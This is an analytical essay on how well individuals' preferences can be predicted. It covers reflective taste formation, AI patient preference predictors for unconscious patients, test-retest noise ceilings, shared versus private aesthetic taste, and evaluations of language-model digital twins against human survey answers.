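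What Ana would want after reflection may not have a single answer. Suppose she has played folk and free jazz once each, and every evening she picks one with probability proportional to how often she has played it. Whichever she picks on the first evening becomes twice as likely as the other on the second. Over 100 evenings, the number of jazz evenings is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Even an assistant that knew this rule perfectly could not usefully predict her eventual taste before the first evening. If eight of the first ten evenings went to jazz, it could forecast a long-run jazz share of about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points, but only because her taste had started to form.

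Real listeners have leanings of their own, so the first evening affects them less than this. But the order in which Ana hears the records, or her mood when a friend plays her the best one, could plausibly have a lasting effect on her taste. Yudkowsky allowed for such cases, calling the unpredictability "spread", and wanted the AI to act only where the possible outcomes largely agree. A less strict rule would let the AI pick any outcome that the person would be happy with. That seems fine for choosing tonight's record. It is less satisfactory when Ana sings in a folk choir in one outcome and spends her savings on festivals in another, because this view leaves that choice to her.

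Somebody also has to decide what counts as reflection. The ideal Ana might listen for one year or ten, alone or with friends, with or without the critics' opinions, and she might or might not keep the real Ana's impatience. Each choice could lead to a different taste. If the developer makes these choices, the result depends partly on the developer's idea of good judgement, so the process needs to be one that Ana would choose. Yudkowsky accepted this, and said that people's wishes should also determine how the extrapolation is done.

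That raises the same problem again, because Ana may have no settled view about how she ought to reflect. She would probably still trust an opinion formed after several hearings more than one formed to please a friend. Views like this rule out the worst ways of reflecting but leave many acceptable ones, so the assistant still cannot deduce one right answer from what she has said.

Another objection is that a model may have to simulate ten years of listening, record by record, to predict what Ana would think at the end of them, because each reaction depends on the ones before. A detailed enough simulation would in effect contain a second Ana who did the listening. The taste would then still come from a listener's experience, but not from the experience of the Ana who asked. If the simulated Ana could enjoy or suffer anything, running her through ten years to produce a playlist would also need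 a moral justification.

Nobody knows how much detail such predictions need. A friend who says "give it a month" is often right without simulating anything, and an assistant could presumably do as well. The objection has little force against short-range forecasts like these, but much more against the idea that a model could predict a person's fully considered preferences and spare them the process of forming those preferences themselves.

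### Patients who cannot be asked

The hardest case for the view that preferences are a person's own to form is an unconscious patient. Unlike Ana, who can always put on another record, the patient cannot form a preference about anything. Somebody still has to decide whether doctors should restart the patient's heart if it stops, and the view gives the doctors no guidance.

In many countries, relatives must decide by substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question, what the patient would have decided if able to, and a moral claim, that this decision is the right one. Ideally the patient has answered the factual question in advance. But according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, most people never write down their wishes, and existing documents often don't cover the situation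 that arises.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their relatives or chosen representatives tried to guess their answers. Across 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, the guesses were right 68% of the time. They were no better when the patient had chosen the representative, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

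A guess that is right 68% of the time provides about a tenth of a bit of information if both answers to a yes-or-no question were equally likely beforehand. Some of the relatives' errors may occur because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care are stable but that about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. The same article describes relatives as no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with 68% accuracy unless one answer was much more common than the other.

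*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea of using statistics instead to 2007. Annette Rid and David Wendler set it out formally in 2014. Their patient preference predictor would use surveys of large numbers of people about imaginary medical situations to estimate an unconscious patient's wishes from characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. Critics objected that this disregards the patient as an individual. A retired Catholic teacher, for example, might well refuse to have their treatment decided by what other retired Catholic teachers want.

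In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed to answer this objection with a language model trained further on the patient's own data, such as emails, social media posts and medical records. They described it as a kind of digital twin, a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. They hoped it would be more accurate and might also spare relatives some of the distress of deciding alone.

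### Objections to the personalised predictor

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) poses a dilemma for this proposal. If the patient's data includes statements that bear on the decision, relatives and doctors should read them directly, because training a model on them loses who the patient was talking to, when, and whether it was a joke. If the data includes nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns in the general population and express them in the patient's own style. For example, it might have learned a correlation between refusing life support and ordering Chinese takeaways while watching horror films. The family would have no way to tell that the patient's apparent words were based on such a correlation.

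Marchegiani would use AI as a search engine instead. The AI would find the patient's relevant statements, quote them exactly with their date and context, and sort them into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh the statements.

This is a persuasive objection to attributing to patients views they never expressed, but the dilemma is too simple. Many patients will have said nothing about ventilators but made hundreds of remarks about pain, independence and being a burden, none of which settles the matter alone. Someone has to combine these remarks, and relatives who had known the patient for years misjudged the patient's wishes about a third of the time. A trial could compare families who see only the quotations with families who also see a model's estimate.

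*Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy* (Daus, 2025) makes the objection closest to the argument about Ana. Daus thinks that autonomy is valuable partly because it lets people work out which of their preferences matter most, and that thinking about death helps them do this by reminding them that their time is limited. A predictor would take over this thinking from patients and relatives, so a more accurate prediction could still leave them worse off.

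An unconscious patient isn't thinking about what they would want, so the people who would lose out are the relatives, and healthy people who stop asking themselves what they would want because they expect a model to work it out. Earp and colleagues count it as a benefit if a predictor makes the decision less agonising for relatives, but Daus thinks some of the agony is part of facing the death of someone you love. It seems harsh to impose that on families for their own good. The argument about healthy people is stronger, because they can still form a view and may use the predictor as an excuse not to.

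### What the tests have found

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer their published critics and say they have not yet finished a detailed prototype. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who had argued that a model that predicts a patient's preferences could not grasp the reasoning behind them, later helped build the closest thing to a prototype.

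*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes that system, which was trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and did not involve a chatbot imitating anyone. The researchers trained one model on demographic data, one on the sort of data found in medical records, and one on richer information about each person's preferences. All three were more accurate than a person's own partner at predicting whether that person would want resuscitation. The best accuracy was 70.6%, only slightly above the 68% for relatives in the 2006 review, though the two figures come from different questions and different people.

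Two other studies tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on artificial patients generated from real patients' answers.

| Test | Earlier answers given to GPT-4 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment, 50 artificial patients | 5 | 53% |
| | 10 | 64% |
| | 28 | 70.5% |
| Kidney transplant, 605 artificial patients | 1 | 75.5% |
| | 3 | 78.2% |
| | 5 | 80.0% |

In the cancer study, *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked for choices between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects on health and cost. The figures for 5 and 10 answers come from a separate experiment, in which accuracy levelled off after 10. In the kidney study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues asked which of two kidneys a patient would accept, given how long each would work and how long the wait would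 be. Accuracy was 75.5% with one earlier answer, and four more added less than five percentage points. This suggests that much of the accuracy came from wishes that most patients share, such as wanting a kidney that lasts.

Artificial patients are also the wrong subjects for this question. In the kidney study, a statistical model gave each of them fixed weights for the features of a kidney and generated their choices from those weights, so their preferences were definite from the start and could not change. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 can recover a stable preference from a few examples, but not how well a model would do with someone who had never thought about the matter, or whose priorities shifted when they fell ill.

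Testing a predictor on the patients it is meant for is much harder. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* reports on a researcher named Ahmad, who is developing predictors from data collected at Harborview, a Seattle hospital, and hopes they will be right about two-thirds of the time. Ahmad can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was right. Survivors may not be typical, since patients who wanted less treatment are presumably less likely to survive. Earp and colleagues add that a serious illness can be a transformative experience in Paul's sense, so even a patient who recovers may not give the answer they would have given before the illness.

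Their solution is to test predictors mostly on healthy people responding to imaginary situations and, where possible, on people close to losing capacity, who are asked shortly before they lose it and again after they recover. This allows a fair comparison between models and relatives, but it does not establish what an unconscious patient would have wanted. If the patient had never considered the question, there may be no answer to find. For example, the patient might have accepted resuscitation if the doctor had begun with the chance of survival, but refused if the doctor had begun with the risk of brain damage.

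Earp and colleagues report a proposal by Ballantyne and Style that would avoid much of this difficulty. People would use the predictor while they are still well to draft a statement of their wishes, which they could then correct and approve. The model would do most of the writing, but the person would still have to decide whether they stood by each line, so the result would be something like their own declaration rather than a forecast. According to NUS's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project in Singapore is building a similar assistant for people who can still answer questions. It takes them through medical scenarios to learn how they weigh, for instance, a longer life against their independence, and does not treat their preferences as fixed. People will at least have had the chance to decide for themselves, though the choice and wording of the scenarios will influence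 what they decide, as with any question.

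## How much of a person's taste can be predicted at all

Someone who gives a film four stars today may give it three next month without having changed their mind. A model based only on their taste will predict the same rating both times and get at least one wrong, so a person's inconsistency limits how accurately anyone can predict their ratings. Researchers measure how consistent people are by asking them the same questions again later. This measure, called test-retest consistency, is the share of answers that stay the same or, for ratings on a scale, the correlation between the two sets of ratings.

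In a 2009 experiment, people rated the same films more than once. The typical gap between two ratings of a film by the same person, measured as a root mean square (which gives large differences extra weight), was 0.56 to 0.82 stars out of five, depending on which sets of ratings the researchers compared. Both ratings contain some error. If a model predicted each person's true opinion of each film perfectly, only the rating would contain error, so the typical gap between prediction and rating would be smaller by a factor of √2, at about 0.4 to 0.6 stars. Researchers who build recommender systems call this limit the magic barrier.

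### The noise ceiling

For correlations, the limit follows from a simple model in which each rating is the sum of the person's real opinion and random noise. Suppose the opinions have a variance of 64 and the noise a variance of 36, so the ratings have a variance of 100. Two sets of ratings by the same person then correlate at 64/100 = 0.64, because only the opinions carry over from one to the next. A perfect model predicts the opinion itself. The standard deviations are 8 for opinions and 10 for ratings, so its predictions correlate with either set of ratings at 64/(8 × 10) = 0.8. In general,

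highest possible correlation = √(test-retest correlation)

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) takes this rule from classical test theory and calls the result the noise ceiling. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (Bellogín, Said and de Vries) reports that the developers of an early email-based film recommender cited the same rule.

A perfect model would predict someone's next rating better than their last rating does, with a correlation of 0.8 rather than 0.64. Even an imperfect model can do better than the last rating. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) analysed data from 1,682 people who had arranged faces on a screen, placing them further apart the more different they seemed. A model fitted to some of a person's arrangements correlated at 0.34 with the rest, while the person's own arrangements correlated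 with each other at only 0.31. The model was still well below the ceiling, which was about 0.56 by the square-root rule.

The rule assumes the noise is independent between sessions and the person's opinion stays the same. If people remember their earlier answers, the estimated ceiling will be too high, and if their taste really changes between the two sessions, it will be too low. Because preferences can depend on how a question is worded, a ceiling measured with one wording may not hold for another.

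A model that reaches 0.8 in the example captures the person's taste perfectly, because its only errors come from noise. The ceiling therefore limits a model's test score, but it isn't evidence that a model can't learn what someone wants.

Some people's ratings can be predicted less accurately than others'. Bellogín and colleagues split the users of a film site, Moviepilot, into halves by how much each person's ratings varied among films of the same kind. A standard recommender's typical error was 20 points out of 100 for the steadier half and 26 for the other. They treat the second group as less consistent, and among users who had re-rated films, those with more varied ratings tended to contradict themselves more, though the correlation was moderate (0.46 for the best version of the measure). But someone who loves a few comedies and hates the rest may have a sharp and stable taste that the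 recommender can't detect, and would still be harder to predict than someone who gives every comedy 70.

### Why normalised accuracy can mislead

Developers often correct for inconsistency by dividing a model's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes the use of this measure, called normalised accuracy, for digital twins. If a model predicts 68% of a person's answers correctly, and the person repeats 80% of their own answers when asked again, the normalised accuracy is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. This means the model matches the person's answers 85% as often as the person does on a retest, not that it captures 85% of the person's taste.

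Suppose 68% of people give the same answer to each yes-or-no question in a survey. A program that predicts the majority answer for everyone is right 68% of the time. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, the program's normalised accuracy is 0.85 (68% divided by 80%), although it does not distinguish between people. If 76% of people agree on each question and they still repeat their own answers 80% of the time, its normalised accuracy rises to 0.95.

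Dividing a model's accuracy by a person's 80% self-agreement also sets the ceiling too low. Someone who picks their favoured option 89% of the time gives the same answer twice only about 80% of the time, because either answer can be a slip. A model that knew every favoured option would match 89% of their answers, for a normalised accuracy of 1.11.

It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between the majority answer and the real ceiling a model covers:

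(model's accuracy − majority's accuracy) / (ceiling − majority's accuracy)

A model that is right 74% of the time has a normalised accuracy of 0.93, but by this formula it scores (74 − 68)/(89 − 68), or 0.29. It has learned less than a third of what could be learned about individuals. The program that always gives the majority answer scores zero.

Ratings on a scale can make a model look even more accurate than it is, because common measures give credit for near misses. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) calculates accuracy as 1 minus the average error, where the error is a fraction of the scale's range. If a model predicts 6 and the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale, it is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83. A model that always predicted 4 would score 0.71 if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale. Credit for near misses probably helps explain why a language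 model given no information about a person scored 0.734 and one given the person's full data scored 0.748, in the figures that Kinzinger and Hartmann quote from that work.

The accuracy we can reasonably expect also depends on whose choices the model is predicting. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences among AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes on each pair. The raters were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and split three to two on 46.6%. If a model always picks the winner in the first two groups and can only guess in the third, its accuracy is 0.173 + 0.361 + 0.5 × 0.466 = 0.767. *TASTE* therefore treats any accuracy above 0.78 as suspect, most likely a sign that test data has leaked into training.

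That limit applies to predicting what the panel prefers. A model of one designer could do better if the votes were close because people had firm but different tastes. Only asking each person twice would show whether they did.

### How much taste people share

Psychologists used to report that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, and they supported this with reliability figures above 0.9. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once More*, pointed out that these figures describe the average rating of a whole group. If any two raters correlate at r, the average of n raters has a reliability of

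nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 80 raters correlate with each other at only 0.10, the reliability of their average ratings is 8/8.9, or 0.90. Another group of 80 would produce nearly the same averages, even though any two people in it would hardly agree.

Low agreement between two people doesn't prove that their tastes differ. If two raters' scores correlate at 0.4, and each rater's scores correlate at 0.4 with their own from a week before, the consistent part of their judgements could be identical. Hönekopp therefore had every judge rate every face twice, a week apart, and separated the variation in the ratings into three main parts. Shared taste is the variation between faces in their average rating. Private taste is the variation from a person repeatedly rating particular faces higher or lower than other judges do. Most of the rest is noise.

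In three experiments, private taste accounted for 49%, 56% and 44% of the private and shared variation combined. The highest figure came from an experiment that deliberately mixed Asian, Black and white judges, who rated faces from all three groups. These percentages exclude some judges' tendency to give every face a higher rating. Counting that tendency as private taste raises the percentages to between 57% and 65%. Judges who gave higher ratings also tended to look at the faces for longer, which suggests that at least some of the difference was real.

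A later twin study also put agreement about faces at around 50%, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder*. It found that even identical twins disagree, mostly because of experiences unique to each of them. This makes it harder for an assistant to infer someone's private taste from their family or background.

Taste in faces is easier to predict than taste in art because people share more of it. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (2016), Leder, Goller and colleagues used Hönekopp's method with 95 women, who rated 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. Among the women who rated according to their own taste, private taste made up 74% of the consistent variation for paintings and 36% for faces. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* reports a private share of 61% for operatic singing and 74% for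 pop singing.

These results limit how accurately a model can predict one person's ratings. The predictions of a model based only on average opinion can have a correlation of at most √(retest correlation × shared proportion) with those ratings. A perfect model of the person would reach the noise ceiling.

| | Private share | Retest correlation | Best possible from the average | Best possible from a personal model |
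|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (Hönekopp, first experiment) | 49% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Faces (Leder and colleagues) | 36% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Abstract paintings (Leder and colleagues) | 74% | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Operatic singing | 61% | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Pop singing | 74% | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.70 |

The last two rows are rough, because the retest correlation of 0.49 is an average over all the kinds of voice in the study. Still, it is clear that where people share a taste, prediction is easy and personalisation can add little. In Leder and colleagues' data, the average opinion of a face could correlate with one woman's rating at up to 0.72 without anyone asking her a question, and perfect knowledge of her taste would add only 0.17. For abstract paintings, the average is a poor guide, and perfect knowledge of her taste would nearly double the correlation.

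### Choosing from a shortlist

The private share also depends on which options people are comparing. Hönekopp divided the faces in each experiment into those with middling average ratings and those near the top or bottom. Private taste accounted for 84% of the consistent variation among the middling faces but 35% among the others. The amount of private taste hardly differed between the two sets, but the amount of shared taste was nearly ten times greater in the second set, which included faces that almost everyone liked or disliked.

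An assistant usually has to choose among options like the middling faces. Once it has discarded the hotels that have bad reviews or are over budget, average opinion is of little further use, and the choice among the remaining five depends mainly on the traveller. A developer who tests the assistant on a random mixture of good and terrible hotels will find high accuracy, but that is little evidence of how well it predicts this last choice.

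### How much of the private part models can reach

A gap between two ceilings shows only that there is something to learn about a person. Higashi tested how much of it a model can learn from a few answers, using ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. Like LoRe, the model describes a new person by how much weight they give to a few shared dimensions.

For the attractiveness of faces, the average opinion correlated with a new person's ratings at 0.590, and a model that had seen 20 of that person's ratings reached 0.622. The gain for artworks was about three times as large, 0.092 after 20 ratings, and rose to 0.123 after 100. Photographs fell between faces and artworks in some respects, but the gains from reweighting were as small as for faces. For the pleasantness of smells there was no detectable gain. So personal data does help, unlike the personal weights that researchers fitted to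 choices between chatbot replies, and it helps most where the share of private taste is high, as expected from the table. But the gain for artworks is well short of the 0.41 gap between the two ceilings for abstract paintings, though this comparison is loose because the pictures and the people were different.

Higashi also examined how people's tastes differ. Nearly everyone valued the same qualities in faces but gave them different weights, so the average opinion was at least right about which qualities people liked. With artworks, most raters preferred figurative pictures to abstract ones, but 28% leaned the other way. For them the average is misleading on that dimension, and an assistant that relies on it will keep recommending figurative pictures to people who prefer abstract ones. In another group that rated the same artworks, far fewer people leaned against the majority. The proportion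 of unusual tastes therefore depends on who is rating as well as on what they rate, and a private share measured on Viennese psychology students may not hold for an assistant's users.

### What people can predict about themselves and each other

Asking people what they will enjoy, the obvious alternative to a model, is less reliable than it sounds. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, 2009) reports experiments in which women students forecast how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with one of eight men, then went on the date. Some based their forecast on the man's photograph and a profile listing details such as his age, height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating of her own date with him. After making their forecasts, all the women saw the information they had not yet been given, so they went into the date knowing the same things.

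National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that the stranger's rating roughly halved the error. In a second experiment, 88 students forecast how they would feel about an evaluation by their peers, and the stranger's rating also worked better than a description of the event. The participants still believed information about the event would be more useful.

The speed-dating comparison involved only 25 women, and a stranger's rating shows roughly how enjoyable a five-minute date is, as well as her opinion of one man. Someone looking at a photograph may badly misjudge how enjoyable such a date is. Gilbert's explanation is that people mostly like the same things. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he predicts that if two random people ranked all possible human experiences from best to worst, the lists would overlap by 99%. That is plausible,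 but such a list runs from falling in love to breaking a leg, and Hönekopp's results show how much a wide range of options inflates agreement. Gilbert accepts that the method fails where reactions vary widely, as they do for abstract art, where the ratings of any two of Leder and colleagues' participants correlated at only about 0.2. One stranger's opinion of an abstract painting is therefore close to useless for predicting another person's, and even the average opinion of a thousand strangers would correlate with that person's at only about 0.43.

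In *Making sense of recommendations* (2019), Yeomans, Shah and colleagues found that a recommender system was clearly better than friends and relatives at predicting how people would rate jokes, even though jokes seem to favour people who have laughed together for years. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes one of the experiments in Valley News (2016). Sixty-one pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives, took part. Each person rated 12 jokes, then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. The system made the same predictions from the same four ratings, using patterns in the ratings of 454 people. Its advantage held in further contests with thousands of people, but participants were still reluctant to rely on it.

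The partners knew each other but had little idea how other people reacted to the jokes, while the recommender had data on hundreds of reactions to every joke and almost none on the person. Its more accurate predictions may therefore owe more to information about the jokes than to a model of anybody's sense of humour. The task also leaves out something friends do well, which is picking a joke that suits the moment or refers to an evening they both remember.

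Later work has extended the result and made it look less remarkable. The Swiss models of resuscitation wishes, published in 2025, also predicted people's wishes better than their partners did, using survey data and no knowledge of the couple's life together. Higashi's analysis includes 11,067 people who rated jokes online, and this dataset showed the weakest shared taste of any it covered, with the average rating correlating at only 0.34 with an individual's. The average therefore leaves much of a person's taste in jokes unexplained, yet a system with four ratings and some statistics could still outdo a spouse. So outdoing a spouse is weak evidence that a model has learned much about someone. Beating the average rating of the same jokes would be better evidence, because a model can only do that by learning something about the person.

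## Whether AI models of individuals beat a good average

The most ambitious way to predict someone's answers is to have a language model act as their digital twin. A two-hour interview or 500 survey answers should reveal far more about a person than four joke ratings, which are enough to make better predictions than a spouse. The two largest tests seem to disagree about whether they do. In one, the twins' accuracy was about two-thirds of the way from that of a good average to people's consistency with their own answers. In the other, a twin given 500 of a person's answers was barely more accurate than a model that knew nothing about them.

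### What a two-hour interview adds

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on current issues. The participants then took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

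In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 answered for each participant. The researchers varied what information they gave it about the person and always withheld the answer it had to predict. The table gives the results for 150 GSS questions. Its last column shows how much of the gap each method closed between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the accuracy of people's own retest answers.

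| Basis for the prediction | Correct | Normalised accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
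| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

The last column is more informative than normalised accuracy, but it still overstates the twins' performance because it uses people's retest scores as the ceiling. If people's inconsistency comes from simple slips, the real ceiling is nearer 88%, and the best twins covered 46% of the distance to it. With either ceiling, the best twins captured a lot about individuals that demographic facts did not reveal.

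Some of this came from finding answers in the transcript. Park and colleagues removed 27 GSS questions that closely resembled interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions and evidence for the answers to about four in ten more. For example, a model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inference is useful for an assistant, and the trip planner used it to draw conclusions from a knee replacement. But it works better for predicting someone's circumstances and beliefs than for predicting which of two paintings they would hang.

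When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The remaining fifth therefore provided about three-quarters of the full interview's advantage over guessing the most common answer. At one bit per letter, a full transcript of about 6,500 words carries about 32,000 bits, and a fifth of it carries about 6,500. That fits Gwern's guess that the major differences between people amount to kilobits, at least for those the GSS measures.

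Conventional statistical methods did about as well as the best twins. Decision trees trained on other participants' answers to the same question reached 72.6%, and a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 75.2% after training on other participants' interviews and answers. Both methods need hundreds of people to answer a question before they can predict anyone's answer to it. The twins didn't need other people's answers, which matters for an assistant because most of the questions it faces have never been in a survey.

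Interviews and survey answers did not help the twins predict how people would play economic games, in which players decided, for example, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to trust one. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given survey answers and a two-hour interview about the person's life were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for twins given only demographic facts. Predicting the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The twins' choices were too close to the ones that earn the most money.

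Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds equity in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed, but made the later revisions after it was founded.

### What 500 answers add to an unrelated question

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins on questions less closely related to the information the model had. They used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article, apply for a particular job or accept an algorithm that screens job applicants. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, then answered the same questions.

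| What GPT-4.1 knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

This accuracy measure gives credit for near misses, so even random answers score 0.629. A model given no information about the person scored 88% of the way from random answers to the full twin. The difference in accuracy between using 14 facts and using 500 answers is small enough to be due to chance.

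The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers to a question also had twins that gave higher answers. The 500 answers improved the correlation, but at 0.197, the twins explained only about 4% of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

They then found five patterns in the errors, including too little variety. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from its own human's, but only 0.175 away from that of a model given no personal information. The twins also relied on stereotypes, since their answers were even closer (0.132) to those of twins given only the 14 demographic facts. And they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The people whom pooled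 models already serve worst may therefore gain least from a twin.

The other two distortions were in the twins' beliefs and reasoning. The twins trusted other people more than their humans did and worried less about technology. For instance, they were more willing to accept algorithmic hiring. They were also too rational and too well informed, and tended to answer factual questions correctly even when their humans would not. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which introduced the dataset, had found the same thing. In one task with a mathematically best answer, the twins always chose it, while people did so about 30% of the time.

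This last distortion is relevant to constructed preferences. People often like an option more when a similar but worse one appears beside it, or when it sits in the middle of the range. The twins in the new studies showed neither effect. They also showed no tendency to stick with a preselected option in a newly designed experiment, but a strong one in a famous experiment, presumably because their training data included descriptions of it. A twin that is unaffected by such influences will predict more consistent choices than the person makes. That could be useful for an assistant meant to follow the stable part of someone's preferences rather than the effects of wording, but only if the person would endorse the twin's consistent answers, which these studies did not test.

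Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, but the highest correlation they found was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. They also trained a conventional statistical model on other people's answers to each new question and everyone's 500 earlier answers. Even with data from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that the main problem is the data. Either 500 answers to standard psychological questions do little to predict whether someone will share an article, or much of the variation in a single answer is noise that no data could predict.

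### Why the two results look opposed

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In their first test, the Twin-2K-500 twins had a normalised accuracy of 0.88, which seems as good as any result in the GSS study, but the test did not compare them with twins given only demographic facts. When Peng and colleagues made that comparison on new questions, the Twin-2K-500 twins did no better. In the GSS study, however, models based on interviews were more accurate than models based on demographic facts, by nine percentage points.

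The two studies also calculate correlations differently, Park and colleagues across questions for each person and Peng and colleagues across people for each question. The first method can produce a high correlation for a model that can't tell people apart. If most people score higher on agreeableness than on neuroticism, for example, a program that gives everyone the same typical profile will correlate well with most individuals. In the personality test, twins given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73, although their average error was no smaller than from predicting the sample average for everyone.

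Two models in the same study can also be equally accurate but differ in how well their predictions correlate with people's answers. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographic facts predicts 3 for both, while their full twins predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

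A personal assistant needs a slightly different measure from either of these, which is whether the twin orders one person's options better than the average opinion does. A correlation across people suits a company deciding whom to send an offer, because the company has to rank people. An assistant has to rank hotels for one person. A twin that overrates every hotel by one point still gets that ranking right, but one that ranks hotels as the average guest would is no more useful than the average. Higashi's analysis of faces and artworks measured this, but few studies of digital twins have.

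How closely the data relate to the question probably matters more than the choice of measure. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German household survey, using small open models and up to 900 answers per person, and tested them on 183 other questions from the same survey. On the measures Peng and colleagues used, the best correlation was 0.590, three times as high as theirs, but the best accuracy, 78.8%, was only four points higher. A model can infer many of the remaining answers from a survey that asks about someone's job, income and family in several ways, whereas a personality test has no comparable connection to a decision about sharing an article.

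The same pattern appears within the GSS study, where the interviews helped with attitudes and circumstances but not with the games. CNews' *Ученые СПбГУ выяснили, какие психологические особенности человека способен воспроизводить ИИ* describes a Russian study of 645 people that also shows it. Researchers at St Petersburg State University and two other institutes interviewed each participant, measured 38 traits, values and attitudes with standard questionnaires, and had five language models predict the questionnaire answers from the interview. The models did best on religiosity and extraversion, which people reveal quite directly when they talk about themselves, and worse on hidden anxiety, attitudes to pleasure and ideas about justice.

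The Russian models also idealised people, describing participants as kinder, more honest, less narcissistic and less materialistic than the questionnaires did. An assistant with this bias would underestimate how much its user wants an expensive hotel. For some traits, a shorter, more relevant extract from the interview worked better than a longer one, so collecting more data about a person doesn't guarantee a better model.

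Differences between the language models explain less of the disagreement. An earlier version of the GSS study used GPT-4o, which is older than the GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues used. That version still reported a normalised accuracy of 0.86 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.74 with demographic facts. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised the 0.86 to 0.92, though other changes in the analysis may explain some of the increase.

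Park and colleagues also used the newer model to check for the distortions that Peng and colleagues had found. Twins given only demographic facts agreed with a generic model 75% of the time and with their own human 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with their own human 73% of the time. These twins still varied less than people, but the gap shrank by 57%. Their excessive rationality in the games did not decrease. So enough relevant data can make a twin more like its human than like the generic model, at least on questions close to that data.

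### Knowing the average reaction but not the person's

A model can predict how people react on average without being able to predict how a given person will react. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) separated these two abilities. They used 12 classic experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data, each of which gave participants one of two versions of a problem. They subtracted the average for that version from each person's answer, and did the same for the digital twins' answers, which GPT-4.1-mini generated. Any remaining correlation between the people's answers and the twins' had to come from information about the individual.

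The median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a problem shifts people's answers, the average effect was 0.94 standard deviations among the twins and 0.76 among people, so the twins reproduced it well. But the correlation between individual twins and their humans was 0.003, so the predictions would have been just as good if the researchers had shuffled the twins among the participants.

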